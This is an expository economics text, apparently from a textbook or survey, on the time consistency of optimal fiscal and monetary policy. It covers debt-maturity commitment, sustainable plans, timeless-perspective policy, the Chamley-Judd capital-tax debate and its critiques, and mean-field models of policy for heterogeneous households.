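A government that issues money is also tempted to raise prices unexpectedly to reduce the real value of what it owes. Svensson, Persson and Persson (1987), in *Time Consistency of Fiscal and Monetary Policy*, proposed to remove both temptations by managing two kinds of debt. Indexed bonds, whose payments rise with prices, would deal with the incentive to change taxes, and nominal bonds, which pay fixed sums of money, would deal with the incentive to inflate.

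Their idea was to leave the successor with no net nominal debt. Let $N$ be the value of the cash and nominal bonds the public holds, minus the government's nominal claims on the public. At price level $P$, the real burden on the government is $N/P$. When $N$ is zero, a jump in prices leaves this burden unchanged.

Calvo and Obstfeld (1990) found the error in *Time Consistency of Fiscal and Monetary Policy*. Under the proposed debts, the original plan satisfies the successor's first-order conditions but is not its best choice. The market value of nominal bonds depends on expected inflation, so a successor can change $N$ by announcing slightly different inflation for later years. If it makes $N$ slightly negative, so that the public owes it money on balance, it can then multiply the real value of its claims by engineering a large fall in prices. Claims worth 1% of a year's output at the old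 prices are worth a whole year's output after prices fall by 99%.

The two steps help the successor only in combination, by letting it raise revenue without distortionary taxes. The failure resembles the one in Mirrlees's example, where the first-order condition also did not rule out a profitable large deviation, except that here a later leader deviates instead of a follower.

Persson, Persson and Svensson (2006) correct their earlier argument in *Time Consistency of Fiscal and Monetary Policy*. They show that each government should leave its successor nominal and indexed debt with a particular maturity structure, at which the marginal benefit of surprise inflation equals its marginal cost. The successor must therefore inherit some nominal liabilities, because otherwise surprise inflation would have a cost but no benefit. Unlike earlier results of this kind, theirs also covers Ramsey policies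 with positive inflation and positive nominal interest rates.

### Taxes above the revenue peak

Debortoli and colleagues found a different gap in the original argument, one that arises even without money or surprise inflation. The Laffer curve shows how much revenue each tax rate raises. In their example it peaks at a tax rate of 60%, and two rates, one on each side of the peak, can produce the same surplus. The government can use debt to force its successor to raise a certain amount, but not to raise it at the higher rate.

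This matters when the first government has a large debt. If it promises very high taxes later, people expect to consume little then, so they pay more for its bonds today. The table compares the debt of 0.28 used earlier with a debt of 0.42.

| | Initial debt of 0.28 | Initial debt of 0.42 |
|---|---|---|
| Tax in the first period | 30% | 29% |
| Tax planned for later periods | 50% | 70% |
| Surplus in each later period | 0.15 | 0.15 |
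| Successor's multiplier implied by the method | 2.5 | −3.4 |
| Tax the successor would choose | 50% | 50% |

The government plans to pay its creditors 0.15 in each later period in both cases. With the higher debt, it could sell these payments for 0.36 if people expected the 70% tax, but for only 0.21 if they expected a 50% tax. The successor takes office after the bonds are sold. It chooses the 50% tax because that raises the same surplus and leaves households better off, and the public knows this in advance.

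The negative multiplier implies that the successor would be better off with more debt, because at a tax of 70% cutting the tax raises revenue. A government free to choose its tax would not be in that position. Lucas and Stokey's procedure finds debts and multipliers that satisfy the successor's equations, but the multiplier must also have the right sign. If the successor's problem is concave and the successor has debt to repay at every maturity, a positive multiplier confirms that the original plan is its best choice.

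In this example the method works for debts below 0.35. Between 0.35 and 0.36, the government could pay its debt with taxes below the peak, but the Ramsey plan would raise taxes above it and is therefore time-inconsistent. Above 0.36, the government could pay its debt only with taxes above the peak. No later government would choose those taxes, so no time-consistent policy exists unless the government can default.

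These thresholds are high. With an annual discount factor of 0.96, a period in the example lasts about 17 years, and a debt of 0.35 is more than six years' output. The objection disproves the general claim, but it doesn't show that the method fails for debts of ordinary size. Debortoli and colleagues conclude that the method works in some economies but not others, and that economists have to check it quantitatively.

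### The public's response to a broken promise

Reputation can keep a government to its plan even without debt. V. V. Chari and Patrick Kehoe, and separately Nancy Stokey, applied the theory of repeated games to policy around 1990. They defined a plan as *sustainable*, or credible, if at every date the government prefers to do what people expect of it. It may prefer this because people observe what it does and change their expectations if it does something else. Christopher Phelan and Ennio Stacchetti later extended the approach to taxes in an economy with capital, where the set of sustainable outcomes depends on how much capital the economy has inherited.

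QuantEcon's *Sustainable Plans for a Calvo Model* tests whether the Ramsey plan for money growth is sustainable. People form their expectations first, which fixes current inflation, and the government then sets money growth, $z_t$. A government that broke its promise would withdraw nothing and save the cost of the distorting taxes, $cz_t^2/2$. It keeps the promise if

$$\frac c2z_t^2<\beta\,(v_{t+1}-v^P).$$

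The left side is the gain from deviating. On the right, $v_{t+1}$ is the value of continuing with the plan next period, and $v^P$ is the value of whatever people expect after a broken promise.

The threat must also be credible, because a government would have no reason to fear a punishment that no government would carry out. Every credible plan therefore needs a second credible plan to serve as its punishment, which needs a third, and so on. The game theorist Dilip Abreu found a way to stop this regress with a punishment that restarts whenever a government departs from it.

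QuantEcon's punishment is ten periods of 10% money growth, followed by a restart of the Ramsey plan. The high inflation makes the early periods bad, and the return to the Ramsey plan gives governments a reason to endure them. With a discount factor of 0.85 and $c=2$, the punishment is narrowly credible. A government at its start gets 6.335 by continuing and 6.320 by stopping, because stopping would bring ten more periods of high inflation.

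The Ramsey plan passes the test at every date. The temptation to abandon it is strongest in the long run, when the government withdraws 10.8% of the money stock each period. Stopping then brings a gain of 0.012, followed by a loss of 0.42.

A much milder threat would be enough. Suppose that after a broken promise, people expect a constant money stock forever. This threat is credible because governments that cannot commit do keep the money stock constant under this timing. The loss is then 0.14, still twelve times the gain. With QuantEcon's other parameters unchanged, this milder threat supports the Ramsey plan whenever the discount factor exceeds 0.55.

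If the government moved first in each period, people would see a broken promise before choosing their money balances, so the government could not gain from surprising them. The Ramsey plan would then be sustainable as long as continuing with it was better than the Markov-perfect outcome. Continuing is always better, as shown by the earlier numbers for that timing.

The Ramsey plan easily passes the test for sustainability, but many worse plans pass too, including a constant money stock and the punishment with its ten periods of inflation. This is a weakness of the theory, which shows that a government would keep to the Ramsey plan if people expected it to, but not why they would expect that plan instead of another. QuantEcon raises the related question of whether a government following a credible plan chooses its policy or merely confirms what people already forecast.

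The threat may also be hard to sustain. The government is benevolent, so punishing it hurts the same households whose expectations enforce the punishment. After a broken promise, everybody would do better if people forgave the government and returned to the Ramsey plan at once, but the threat would not deter a government that expected this. Reputation also works only if people can tell a broken promise from a justified response to events, which is easy in a model without shocks and much harder when the government has private information about the economy.

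### Starting the multipliers at their long-run values

Debt and reputation are both meant to preserve the Ramsey plan. Some economists doubt that the plan should be preserved, because it treats the date on which the planner happened to choose it as special. Brendon and Ellison (2017), in *Time-Consistently Undominated Policies*, quote Lars Svensson, one of the economists behind the nominal-debt proposal, asking "What is special about date zero?" They also quote Michael Woodford's warning that the public may pay attention to how a central bank reasons rather than what it announces. A bank that creates inflation "just this time" may persuade people that it will always find a reason to do so.

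Woodford instead proposes policy that is optimal from a *timeless perspective*. The planner starts with the policy that the Ramsey plan would reach in the long run, as if it had committed in the distant past. In the Lagrangian, the multipliers on forward-looking constraints start at their long-run values instead of zero. A later planner who applies the same principle will choose the same policy.

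Brendon and Ellison's example uses the price-setting condition from the earlier monetary model without the shocks, $\pi_t=\beta\pi_{t+1}+\kappa y_t$. The central bank would now like output to be 5% above its normal level, because monopoly power keeps production too low. It minimises the discounted sum of $\pi_t^2+0.048(y_t-0.05)^2$. With $\beta=0.96$ and $\kappa=0.024$, the first-order conditions are

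$$y_t=0.05-0.5m_t,\qquad \pi_t=m_t-m_{t-1}.$$

The Ramsey planner starts with $m_{-1}=0$. The multiplier then rises gradually to 0.1, so prices rise by about 10% in total before inflation stops. A timeless planner starts with $m_{-1}=0.1$, so inflation and the output gap are zero immediately. The table compares these policies with the best constant rate of inflation and with the outcome without commitment. Losses are discounted totals, with the timeless policy's loss set to 100.

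| Policy | Inflation per period | Output above normal | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramsey plan | 0.88% at first, tending to 0 | 4.6% at first, tending to 0 | 71 at the start, rising to 100 |
| Best constant rate | 0.35% | 0.59% | 88 |
| Timeless policy | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| No commitment | 2.31% | 3.85% | 449 |

The timeless policy avoids most of the harm caused by a lack of commitment, but a small constant rate of inflation would be better at every date. The Ramsey planner keeps later inflation at zero because this allows higher output early on. The timeless planner also keeps inflation at zero but never gets the early gain in output.

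The first-order conditions show where the difference comes from. A planner that must choose one inflation rate forever sets $\pi=m-\beta m$. It counts the benefit that lower inflation tomorrow brings today, and discounts the cost of delivering it. The long-run Ramsey condition is $\pi=m-m$, because each period's inflation also affected expectations in the period before, which is discounted less from date zero. The two conditions are the same only if there is no discounting ($\beta=1$).

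Sargent and Yang (2025), in *Machine Learning Calvo's Optimal Plan*, find the same ranking in a version of Calvo's model with logarithmic utility from money balances. Along the Ramsey plan, the continuation value falls steadily towards a limit. The timeless policy starts at that limit, so it delivers the plan's lowest continuation value from the first period onward. A planner restricted to a constant rate of money growth does better, and its choice is just as time-consistent.

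The welfare loss from following the timeless policy can be small. In the earlier linear-quadratic version of Calvo's model, the timeless policy achieves about 99% of the welfare gain of the best constant rate over a constant money stock. In Brendon and Ellison's example, raising the discount factor to 0.99 cuts the advantage of the best constant rate from 12% of the loss to less than 1%. In the earlier example with cost shocks, the central bank did not want to push output above its efficient level. The long-run multiplier is zero in that example, so the timeless and Ramsey policies are the same if the economy starts from rest.

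In other settings the long-run outcome can be very bad. Brendon and Ellison point to models of social insurance in which the Ramsey planner gives people incentives by permanently raising the wealth of the lucky and lowering that of the unlucky. Over time, almost everyone's consumption falls towards zero, even though the planner maximises total utility. The planner accepts this distribution, which nobody would recommend adopting from the first day, to get better incentives early on.

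### A weaker standard that can hold at every date

Brendon and Ellison, who circulated an earlier version of their work as *Time-Consistent Institutional Design*, propose looking for a policy that is never clearly inferior, rather than an optimal one. One policy *dominates* another if policymakers at the current date and every later date would strictly prefer it, and if the advantage does not vanish in the limit. A policy is *time-consistently undominated* if, at every date, no alternative dominates the part of it that remains.

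In the inflation example, the best constant rate meets this standard. It dominates both the timeless policy and the outcome without commitment, so neither of those meets it. The Ramsey plan meets it only at first. Its loss starts at 71 and passes 88 after 16 periods, and from then on every policymaker would prefer the best constant rate.

For more complicated economies, Brendon and Ellison also require a policy to keep its promises in the best way possible, because planners at different dates disagree only about which promises to make. The modeller can then solve the problem in two stages, first finding the best way to keep a given sequence of promises and then choosing the promises. The first-order conditions are the same as in the Ramsey problem, except for the one that links the multipliers of successive periods.

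This standard has a practical advantage when policymakers learn more about the economy. Suppose a central bank discovers after 60 periods that the economy works differently than it had assumed. Under a Ramsey plan, it is unclear whether the bank should start again, keep to the old path, or do what it would have promised at the start had it known. Under Brendon and Ellison's standard, the bank applies the same test to the new facts.

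More than one policy can meet this standard. In the inflation example, a path that alternates between high and low inflation is also undominated, as is one that starts with higher inflation and gradually approaches the best constant rate. Brendon and Ellison choose the constant rate because it treats all periods alike, but they acknowledge that what counts as equal treatment varies from model to model.

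The gradual path is more troubling because policymakers at every date strictly prefer it to the constant rate. It fails to dominate only because its advantage approaches zero as time goes to infinity. Without the clause about the limit, every constant policy would be dominated. The case for the constant rate therefore depends heavily on simplicity and equal treatment.

This standard and the timeless perspective both assume that policymakers can commit themselves to a way of choosing policy. Neither gives a government any new incentive to keep that commitment, so the original temptation remains. In the inflation example, a central bank that has followed the best constant rate for years could cut its loss from 88 to 71 by announcing a new Ramsey plan, if the public believed it.

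## Capital taxation: how assumptions about the multipliers change the answer

In the mid-1980s, Christophe Chamley and Kenneth Judd each concluded that a government that can commit to its policies should eventually stop taxing capital, and most economists accepted this for three decades. Both wrote the private agents' constraints correctly, but their conclusion depended on an assumption about the planner's multipliers that often fails in their own models.

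### Choosing allocations instead of taxes

In the capital-tax economy used earlier to set up the planner's problem, the government had one tax and could not borrow, so the household's Euler equation imposed a separate constraint on the government at every date. A government that can borrow and can tax both labour and capital faces far fewer constraints. The *primal approach* uses this freedom by having the planner choose consumption, labour and capital directly, subject to a single constraint that represents all of the household's behaviour, and then work out the taxes.

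Chari, Nicolini and Teles (2018), in *Optimal Capital Taxation Revisited*, derive this constraint for a representative household. Let $q_t$ be today's price of a unit of goods delivered at date $t$, $w_t$ the wage, $\tau^n_t$ the tax on labour income, and $W_0$ the household's initial wealth after tax. A household that consumes $c_t$ and works $n_t$ has the lifetime budget

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}q_t\left[c_t-(1-\tau^n_t)w_tn_t\right]=W_0.$$

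Write $u_{c,t}$ and $u_{n,t}$ for the marginal utilities of consumption and labour, the second of which is negative. The household's first-order conditions are

$$(1-\tau^n_t)w_t=-\frac{u_{n,t}}{u_{c,t}},\qquad q_t=\beta^t\frac{u_{c,t}}{u_{c,0}}.$$

Substituting both into the budget and multiplying by $u_{c,0}$ gives the *implementability constraint*:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\beta^t\left(u_{c,t}c_t+u_{n,t}n_t\right)=u_{c,0}W_0.$$

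The substitution, which also gave the government's budget in the debt-maturity example, removes all prices and taxes from the constraint except any taxes on initial wealth. Any allocation that satisfies this constraint and the economy's resource constraint is a competitive equilibrium under some set of taxes.

To find those taxes, the planner compares what households are willing to trade with what technology allows. The gap between the two is called a *wedge*. If $F_{n,t}$ and $F_{k,t}$ are the marginal products of labour and capital and $\delta$ is depreciation, the tax rates solve

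$$-\frac{u_{n,t}}{u_{c,t}}=(1-\tau^n_t)F_{n,t},\qquad \frac{u_{c,t}}{\beta u_{c,t+1}}=1+(1-\tau^k_{t+1})(F_{k,t+1}-\delta).$$

Suppose an extra hour of work produces 20 units of goods, and at the planned allocation households would supply it for 15. The labour tax is then 25%. If capital earns 5% and households would choose the planned consumption path at a return of 3%, the tax on capital income is 40%.

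Now let utility be $c^{1-\sigma}/(1-\sigma)$ minus a separate cost of labour. Here $1/\sigma$ is the *intertemporal elasticity of substitution*, which measures how readily people shift consumption between dates when the return on saving changes. If $\phi$ is the multiplier on the implementability constraint and $\lambda_t$ the planner's value of a unit of goods, the condition for consumption from period 1 onward is

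$$\left[1+\phi(1-\sigma)\right]c_t^{-\sigma}=\lambda_t.$$

The bracket is the same at every date except period 0, so from period 1 on the planner trades consumption between dates exactly as households do and has no reason to tax capital. In period 0 the bracket has an extra term, $\phi\sigma W_0/c_0$, because higher initial consumption lowers $u_{c,0}$, which reduces the value of the wealth that the planner has to honour.

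That term can be very large. With log utility ($\sigma=1$), a multiplier of 0.1 and initial wealth of ten times first-period consumption, the tax halves the gross return on capital. If capital earns 4%, this requires a tax of 13 times the income from capital. The government imposes the tax once and never taxes capital again. Such a tax is a levy on existing wealth, and Chamley ruled it out by capping the tax on capital income at 100%.

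### The step that assumes the answer

To see how the zero-tax result arises with the cap in place, write $\lambda_t=u_{c,t}\Lambda_t$, so that $\Lambda_t$ is the planner's value of a unit of goods relative to the household's. Let $R_t$ be the gross return on capital after tax and $R^*_t$ the return before tax. The planner's condition for capital is $\lambda_t=\beta\lambda_{t+1}R^*_{t+1}$, and the household's is $u_{c,t}=\beta u_{c,t+1}R_{t+1}$. Dividing one by the other gives

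$$\frac{R_{t+1}}{R^*_{t+1}}=\frac{\Lambda_{t+1}}{\Lambda_t}.$$

If $\Lambda$ converges to a positive number, the right-hand side tends to 1 and the tax tends to zero, which is Chamley's 1986 theorem. Straub and Werning (2020) point out in *Positive Long-Run Capital Taxation* that Chamley used the multiplier's convergence in his proof without stating it as an assumption.

Assuming that $\Lambda$ settles at a positive value is almost the same as assuming that the tax ends, because under the equation, if $\Lambda$ falls by 1% a year, the government takes 1% of wealth each year. In 1999 Judd assumed only that $\Lambda$ stays between two positive bounds, which implies that the tax averages zero over time. The same objection applies, because $\Lambda$ tends to zero in the cases where Straub and Werning find that the tax should last forever.

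### Workers and capitalists

Judd's 1985 model has two classes. Capitalists own all the capital and do not work. Workers supply a fixed amount of labour and spend everything they receive. The government taxes capital, gives the proceeds to workers and cannot borrow, so the capitalists' behaviour again imposes a constraint at every date:

$$\beta U'(C_t)(C_t+k_{t+1})=U'(C_{t-1})k_t,$$

where $C_t$ is the capitalists' consumption and $U$ their utility, with curvature $\sigma$. Suppose the planner cares only about workers, who consume $c_t$ and have utility $u$. Let $\mu_t$ be the multiplier on this constraint, and $\omega_t=U'(C_t)/u'(c_t)$. The planner's condition for capital is

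$$\frac{u'(c_{t+1})}{u'(c_t)}R^*_{t+1}=\frac1\beta+\omega_t(\mu_{t+1}-\mu_t).$$

If consumption and capital converge to positive constants and $\mu$ also converges to a constant, $R^*$ must equal $1/\beta$. The capitalists' Euler equation makes $R$ equal to $1/\beta$ too, so the tax is zero. Judd's result was striking because it held even for a planner who gives capitalists no weight.

Whether $\mu$ converges depends on the planner's condition for the capitalists' consumption:

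$$\mu_{t+1}=\mu_t\left[1+\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}\frac{C_t}{k_{t+1}}\right]+\frac{C_t}{\beta\sigma\omega_tk_{t+1}}.$$

The multiplier starts at zero, and the last term is always positive. If $\sigma$ is below 1, the bracket is below 1 and the multiplier can level off. If $\sigma$ is above 1, the bracket is above 1, so the multiplier could be constant only at a negative value, which it can't reach because it starts at zero and only increases. Straub and Werning use this contradiction to prove that the economy cannot converge to the zero-tax steady state, or to any other steady state in which everyone's consumption is positive.

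Their numerical example uses a discount factor of 0.95 and sets government purchases at 20% of output in the zero-tax steady state. The table gives the tax as a share of wealth including its return. The waiting time in the first row comes from an approximate solution of their equations.

| $\sigma$ | Bracket in the long run | Wealth tax |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.994 | Tends to zero, but takes three to four centuries to fall below 1% |
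| 1 | 1 | 5% forever |
| 1.25 | 1.011 | Rises to about 85% over some 200 years |

A 1% wealth tax takes a quarter of the income from capital that earns 4%. As $\sigma$ approaches 1 from below, the time the tax takes to fade grows without limit.

When $\sigma$ is 1.25, capital falls in the long run to less than half a percent of its zero-tax level and earns over 600% a year before tax. Output falls by 80%, government purchases absorb nearly all that remains, and workers' consumption tends to zero. A planner who cares only about workers accepts this because it is so far in the future. At a discount factor of 0.95, utility 200 years from now has a weight of about 0.00004.

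The dividing line is $\sigma=1$ because an expected tax has two opposing effects on saving that cancel there, as in Xie's output-tax example. The tax lowers the reward for saving, but it also reduces capitalists' wealth, which leads them to save more. If $\sigma$ is above 1, the wealth effect is stronger, so capitalists save more before the expected tax arrives, which raises wages and tax revenue. The planner therefore promises taxes that rise over time. If $\sigma$ is below 1, capitalists save more when they expect low taxes, so the planner promises taxes that fall.

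A planner with $\sigma$ above 1 that could choose again might well lower the capital tax it had promised, because the threat of a high tax has already encouraged people to save. Most discussions of commitment assume the opposite, that governments break their promises by taxing capital more.

For the first 20 or 30 years, all these paths head towards the same tax of about 5%. The long-run limit, which might be zero or 85%, is therefore a poor guide to what the planner does within anyone's lifetime.

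### The logarithmic case

Kevin Lansing found the first counterexample in *Optimal redistributive capital taxation in a neoclassical growth model* (1999). With log utility, capitalists save a fraction $\beta$ of their wealth whatever taxes they expect, so $k_{t+1}=\beta R_tk_t$. The government therefore cannot influence their saving rate with promises about future taxes.

The planner then faces an ordinary growth problem, except that to add a unit of capital it has to leave capitalists with $1/\beta$ units of goods, of which they save one and consume the rest. Investment therefore has to earn more to be worthwhile, and in the long run the before-tax return $R^*$ is $1/\beta^2$ while the after-tax return $R$ is $1/\beta$. The tax on wealth is $1-\beta$. With $\beta=0.95$, capital earns 10.8% before tax and 5.3% after it, so the government takes about half of capital income forever.

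Lansing treated this as a knife-edge exception and blamed the standard solution method for giving the wrong answer. Reinhorn (2018), in *On optimal redistributive capital taxation*, showed that the method is sound and that Judd's theorem does not apply, because the multipliers never converge. A version of his example in which the planner cares only about workers illustrates this. The discount rate is 5%, and the economy starts with capital earning 10% before tax. The best policy is a constant 50% tax on capital income, and consumption and capital never change.

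The multipliers, however, keep changing. Measured in units of workers' marginal utility, the multiplier on capital starts at 1, falls by 0.05 a year, and becomes negative after 20 years. The multiplier on the capitalists' consumption starts at zero and rises by 1 each year. Policy depends only on the first multiplier plus 0.05 times the second, and that sum is always 1. The same redundancy made the zero condition misleading in Xie's log example.

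Reinhorn also proved a theorem that assumes nothing about multipliers. If consumption, capital and the after-tax return converge to positive values, then either the tax tends to zero or the curvature of the capitalists' utility tends to 1, its value in the log case. He accepts Straub and Werning's mathematics but prefers to set aside utility functions with $\sigma$ above 1, because they lead to collapse, whereas developed economies are stable in the long run.

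The stability of developed economies is a weak argument for excluding values of $\sigma$ above 1. These economies do not follow the policy that a planner with Judd's objective would choose, so their stability is no evidence about where that policy would lead. Straub and Werning note that values above 1 are usually considered more plausible, and excluding them because of their consequences comes close to assuming the zero tax again. The collapse is a better reason to doubt the planner's objective, or the absence of any limit on the tax, than to doubt that $\sigma$ is above 1.

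The same difficulty affects formulas that express the best long-run tax in terms of the elasticity of savings, such as one by Thomas Piketty and Emmanuel Saez. With the utility functions used here, the sum of elasticities in the formula is infinite unless $\sigma$ is 1, so the formula gives a tax of zero whether $\sigma$ is above or below 1. This is wrong when $\sigma$ is above 1, because the formula holds only if the economy converges fast enough to a steady state with positive consumption and capital.

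### A cap that binds forever

Chamley's model has a single type of household, so redistribution plays no part, and the government can borrow. He claimed that the best plan taxes capital income at the maximum rate of 100% until some date and not at all afterwards. Xie's example in this setting has that pattern, with the tax lasting 6.9 years. Chamley argued that the 100% cap could not bind forever, because the marginal utility of consumption would then grow to infinity, "which is absurd".

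Straub and Werning prove that the tax on capital can stay at 100% forever. Once the tax has ended, the planner's condition for consumption is the earlier one, which contains the bracket $1+\phi(1-\sigma)$. Goods always have a positive value to the planner, so the bracket cannot be negative. If $\sigma$ is 2, for example, $\phi$ cannot exceed 1. A larger initial debt means higher taxes on labour and a larger $\phi$. Beyond some level of debt, no plan in which the tax ends can satisfy the condition, so the tax stays at 100% forever.

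The critical debt is smaller than the most the government could repay, so lack of revenue does not force the planner to tax capital permanently. A permanent tax is never optimal if $\sigma$ is below 1, and if $\sigma$ equals 1 it is optimal only at the maximum debt. Under a permanent tax, households earn nothing on their savings after tax, and consumption shrinks at a rate of $\rho/\sigma$, where $\rho$ is the discount rate. With $\rho=0.04$ and $\sigma=2$, consumption halves every 35 years.

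Straub and Werning do not estimate the critical debt level or claim that actual governments have reached it. Their challenge to Chamley is therefore narrower than their challenge to Judd, whose result fails for every $\sigma$ above 1 if the planner favours workers.

They add a different objection for households whose impatience depends on how well off they are. If such an economy reaches a steady state where the cap on the capital tax does not bind, the tax is indeed zero. But then either private wealth is also zero, so there is nothing to tax, or the government has saved enough to abolish labour taxes too. The familiar result, in which workers pay taxes while wealth owners do not, requires a constant rate of impatience.

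Judd's 1999 article also gave an intuitive reason for expecting the tax to end: a permanent tax on capital income is equivalent to a consumption tax that rises forever. If capital earns 4% and the government takes all of it, consumption 50 years from now costs about seven times as much, relative to consumption today, as it would without the tax, which looks like an extreme distortion. But Straub and Werning show, for a linear technology, that once the tax has lasted a long time, extending it by another year adds little efficiency loss and little revenue, and the ratio of the loss to the revenue stays finite, so a permanent tax can still be worthwhile.

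### More taxes and a floor under wealth

In their 2020 reply, Chari and colleagues do not dispute these proofs but question the limits on the government's choices. Most developed countries also tax consumption and dividends. If the planner can use these taxes, it does not need decades of capital income taxes.

They call the force behind the long tax the *confiscation motive*. The planner wants to reduce $u_{c,0}W_0$, the right-hand side of the implementability constraint. If it cannot take wealth directly, it can make the wealth less valuable by inducing households to consume more at the start, which requires low after-tax returns. In the earlier example, the planner wanted to halve the gross return between the first two periods. A consumption tax that is zero in the first period and 100% in every later period has that effect and distorts saving only once. With a cap of 100% on the capital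 income tax, the government can at most reduce each year's after-tax return to zero. At a pre-tax return of 4%, it takes nearly 18 years of full taxation to change the relative price of early and late consumption by the same amount.

Chari and colleagues then remove the motive itself by requiring the planner to leave households with wealth worth at least a given amount in utility. The right-hand side of the implementability constraint becomes a fixed number, and the extra term for period 0 disappears. With the utility function used here, the best plan then never distorts saving, whatever that minimum is.

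The two sides agree on the mathematics but disagree about which restrictions real governments face. Straub and Werning say that their analysis does not apply when the cap on capital taxes covers only the first period, and they exclude consumption taxes because these can act like a seizure of initial wealth. For instance, a constant consumption tax of 25% reduces the purchasing power of existing wealth by a fifth without affecting the choice between consuming now and later.

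Chari and colleagues have the better argument about which taxes to use, since a government that already taxes consumption has little reason to tax capital for decades as a substitute. But the floor on wealth is set outside their model. The lower the floor, the more the government takes from existing owners and the less it taxes labour. Their result is that the government should not distort saving to take this wealth, but it does not determine how much the government should take.

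The floor also affects commitment. Suppose that each government must deliver the value of wealth its predecessor promised, and can make a similar promise for the next period, but is otherwise free. The Ramsey plan is then an equilibrium. The promised value is an extra state variable, like the promises in recursive formulations of the planner's problem. Announcing tax rates one period ahead is generally not enough. Real institutions would find it hard to commit to a value of wealth, because a legislature can fix next year's tax rates far more easily than the utility people will get from their wealth.

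### A permanent tax without collapse

In Straub and Werning's examples with a permanent capital tax, either the economy declines or workers' consumption falls to zero. *Optimal Positive Capital Taxes at Interior Steady States* (Benhabib and Szőke, 2019) shows that neither has to happen. In its model, every household can save, households differ only in initial wealth, the government pays everyone the same lump-sum transfer, and the capital tax is capped below 100%.

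Benhabib and Szőke derive a sufficient condition under which a planner who favours households with little wealth keeps the capital tax at its cap forever, yet consumption, labour and capital can all settle at positive levels. Capital shrinks only until its pre-tax return has risen enough for savers' after-tax return to equal their discount rate. Benhabib and Szőke find the condition plausible for the US wealth distribution.

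This weakens Reinhorn's case for excluding such policies, because here a permanent tax is consistent with a stable economy. His theorem does not rule out such a tax. The only cap on the tax rate in his model is 100%, which cannot bind in a steady state because savers need a positive return.

### Checking a long-run result

A modeller who solves only for a steady state can easily repeat the original mistake. Numerical methods that solve for constant values of all variables and multipliers will find the zero-tax steady state in Judd's economy even when $\sigma$ is 1.25. The negative multiplier there is a warning, because a plan that begins with a multiplier of zero can never reach that steady state. The modeller can avoid the mistake by computing the whole path from the actual starting point, then lengthening the horizon to see whether the multipliers and the tax settle. Both need checking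 because, as the log case shows, a multiplier that keeps growing does not prove that policy keeps changing.

Limits on tax rates need a similar test. If the tax stays at its cap for most of the path, the modeller should solve again with a different cap, since the answer may depend more on the cap than on the economics of saving. Even a tax that eventually ends may last so long that a permanent tax would be nearly as good. Comparing welfare under the two policies shows whether the end date matters.

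The modeller can test whether initial wealth drives the result by holding its value in utility terms fixed and solving the problem again. If the capital tax disappears, the planner was using it to take existing wealth. It also helps to vary the initial debt, because in Chamley's model debt alone can make a temporary tax permanent.

In Judd's economy, the optimal tax also depends on which class the planner favors. Straub and Werning find that, with $\sigma=1.25$ and the economy starting at the zero-tax steady state, the tax keeps rising if the planner wants to help workers and becomes a growing subsidy if it wants to help capitalists. The tax stays at zero only if the planner does not want to redistribute.

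## Policy for a population of differing agents

In most of these models, households are identical or belong to one of two classes. When households differ in wealth and income, the same policy changes their behaviour by different amounts, so the planner faces a separate first-order condition for each type.

In the example of the tax on effort, suppose that a worker earns $a$ per unit of effort, where $a$ is 1 for half of the workers and 2 for the rest. Effort is then $a(1-t)$. A government that maximises revenue needs a separate multiplier $m_a$ for each wage, and its first-order condition for effort gives $m_a=ta$. The best tax is still 1/2, but the multiplier is 1/2 for low-paid workers and 1 for high-paid ones, because each unit of high-paid workers' effort brings in twice as much revenue. With a continuum of wages, the planner has a distribution of multipliers as well as a distribution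 of workers.

Households also move between types as they save, spend and have good or bad luck. In the standard model, associated with Truman Bewley, Mark Huggett and Rao Aiyagari, households' incomes vary at random and they cannot buy insurance against this, so they save as a precaution.

### Nuño's mean-field equations

A *mean field game* has so many small players that each responds to the distribution of the others rather than to any individual. *Optimal Social Policies in Mean Field Games* (Nuño, 2017, *Applied Mathematics & Optimization*) adds a large leader who sets policy to maximise the population's welfare.

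A simple economy is enough to show how his equations work. Households differ only in wealth, $x$, and each supplies one unit of labour. Firms use average wealth, $K$, as capital and pay a wage $w(K)$ and a return $r(K)$. The government taxes capital income at the rate $\tau$ and divides the revenue equally, so a household's income is

$$h=w(K)+r(K)\left[(1-\tau)x+\tau K\right].$$

Random gains and losses of size $\sigma$ also affect its wealth. Let $V(t,x)$ be the most lifetime utility it can expect from date $t$. Using subscripts for derivatives, its value equation and first-order condition are

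$$\rho V=u(c)+V_t+(h-c)V_x+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}V_{xx},\qquad u'(c)=V_x.$$

The household compares the utility of consuming now with the value of the wealth it would otherwise keep. Its choices determine how the distribution of wealth, $p(t,x)$, changes:

$$p_t=-\left[(h-c)p\right]_x+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}p_{xx}.$$

Saving moves households along the wealth scale, and luck spreads them out. Average wealth has to match the distribution, so $K=\int xp\,dx$.

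The leader attaches a multiplier to each of these equations.

| Constraint | Multiplier | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of wealth | $\phi(t,x)$ | Social value of a household with wealth $x$ |
| Value equation | $\theta(t,x)$ | Value of past promises to such households |
| First-order condition | $\eta(t,x)$ | Gap between their saving and what the leader would choose |
| Average wealth | $\lambda(t)$ | Value of more capital through wages, returns and tax revenue |

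For a leader who weights everyone equally, the social value satisfies

$$\rho\phi=u(c)+\lambda(x-K)+\phi_t+(h-c)\phi_x+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\phi_{xx}.$$

This is the household's own value equation with one more term. A household with above-average wealth adds to the capital stock, which affects everyone else's income, and $\lambda$ puts a price on that effect. The conditions for consumption and for the household's value give the other two distributions of multipliers:

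$$\left[u'(c)-\phi_x\right]p+\eta u''(c)=0,\qquad \theta_t=-\left[(h-c)\theta\right]_x+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\theta_{xx}+\eta_x.$$

The equation for $\theta$ is the same as the one for the distribution of wealth, except for the last term, so a promise made to a household stays with that household as its wealth changes. The modeller solves for $V$ and $\phi$ backward in time, and for $p$ and $\theta$ forward from the start.

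The leader's condition for the tax is

$$\int(K-x)\left[p\,\phi_x+\theta V_x\right]dx=0.$$

A slightly higher tax takes from households with above-average wealth and gives to those with less. The term with $\phi_x$ is the social gain from this transfer. The term with $\theta$ accounts for what households did earlier because they expected the higher tax.

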